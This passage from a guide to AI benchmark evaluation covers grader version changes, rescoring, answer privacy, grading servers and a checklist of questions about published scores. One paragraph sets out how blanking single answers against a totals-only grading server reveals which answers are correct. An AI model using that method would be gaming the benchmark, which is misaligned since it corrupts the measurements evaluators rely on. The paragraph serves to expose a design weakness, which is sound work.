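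The changelog also doesn't separate corrections to the problem text from corrections to the reference answer. If only the reference answer changed, Epoch AI could rescore the old submissions by rerunning the stored functions. If the problem text changed, the old submissions answer a different question, so the models have to try the problem again.

### When the grader or a reference changes

Suppose an evaluator tests model X in March with grader 2.0 and model Y in November with grader 3.0. Rescoring the stored responses gives all four combinations:

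| | Grader 2.0 | Grader 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, tested in March | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| Model Y, tested in November | 73.0 | 76.0 |

Joining the two scores as first published would show a five-point rise, from 71.0 to 76.0. With either grader alone, the rise is one or two points. The evaluator should publish both graders' scores and draw a separate line for each grader. If X's responses no longer exist and its developer has withdrawn the model, X can appear only on the old grader's line. Hugging Face could correct the whole Open LLM Leaderboard because it was able to regrade every model.

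Version numbers make such changes visible. The Network recommends numbers with three parts, such as 1.0.0, where the first part changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions or adjustments and the third for bug fixes. This scheme works poorly for graders, because a bug fix can change scores more than a redesign does. Repairing a parser that loses exponents, for example, would change only the third part, although it could reorder a leaderboard. It is safer to change the first part of a grader's version number whenever any stored response gets a different verdict.

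Grading can change without anyone editing the grader, such as when a provider updates the judge or an installer fetches a newer version of SymPy. The evaluator can prevent some of these changes by fixing versions where possible, and can detect others by regrading the same few hundred stored answers before each new run. If a verdict changes, the evaluator should find out why before publishing.

### Keeping the answers private

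Publishing everything makes a score easy to check but can ruin the benchmark, because future models may train on the answers. Even if the reference answers are removed from the published data, a response marked correct reveals the answer when the problems are public. Maintainers who want to keep the answers private can therefore publish the models' responses or the verdict on each problem, but not both.

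Epoch AI has made 12 FrontierMath problems public and recommends the logs of runs on them as the best way to understand its settings. The scores on its benchmarking hub come from the 326 private problems. Readers can therefore inspect the grading procedure but not most of the verdicts, and they could not have found the errors that Epoch AI corrected in June. Some developers may have access to private answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch AI discloses on the benchmark's page.

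A grading server, such as CritPt's, lets anyone test a model without seeing the answers. Everyone uses the same grader until the server's operator changes it, so a published score should include the date and the server's version. A server that returns only a total can still reveal which answers are correct. If someone replaces one function in a batch with a blank and the total falls, the original function was correct. Checking 70 functions this way takes 71 requests, including one for the original batch, which would take eight days at CritPt's default limit of ten requests a day.

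A neutral body could also run the test. According to Defense One (2026), NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme gives developers unseen data and applies common scoring. Its first tasks are in image analysis, including some from genomics and quantum science. Outsiders have to trust such a body's grader, so the grader's measured error rates matter even more than they would if anyone could run it.

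The operator of a private benchmark can still publish most of the items in the checklist. The answer instruction, judge's prompt, time limits, counts and measured error rates reveal no answers as long as any examples in them are invented. The operator can also let independent experts check a sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find.

### Questions to ask about a published score

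- Which version of the benchmark did the evaluator use, and how many problems did it leave out?
- Do the correct, wrong and unreadable answers add up to the number of attempts?
- Did the same version of the grader mark every model in the comparison?
- If a language model was the judge, which answers did it see, and what happened when its output was unreadable?
- How many points did each model lose to timeouts, refusals and missing answers?
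- Has anyone compared the grader's verdicts with people's, using answers from these models?
- Is the gap between the models larger than the grader's measured error could explain?
- If the score is higher than last year's, has the evaluator rescored last year's responses with the current grader?
- Who has had access to the reference answers, and can anyone outside the organisation check them?
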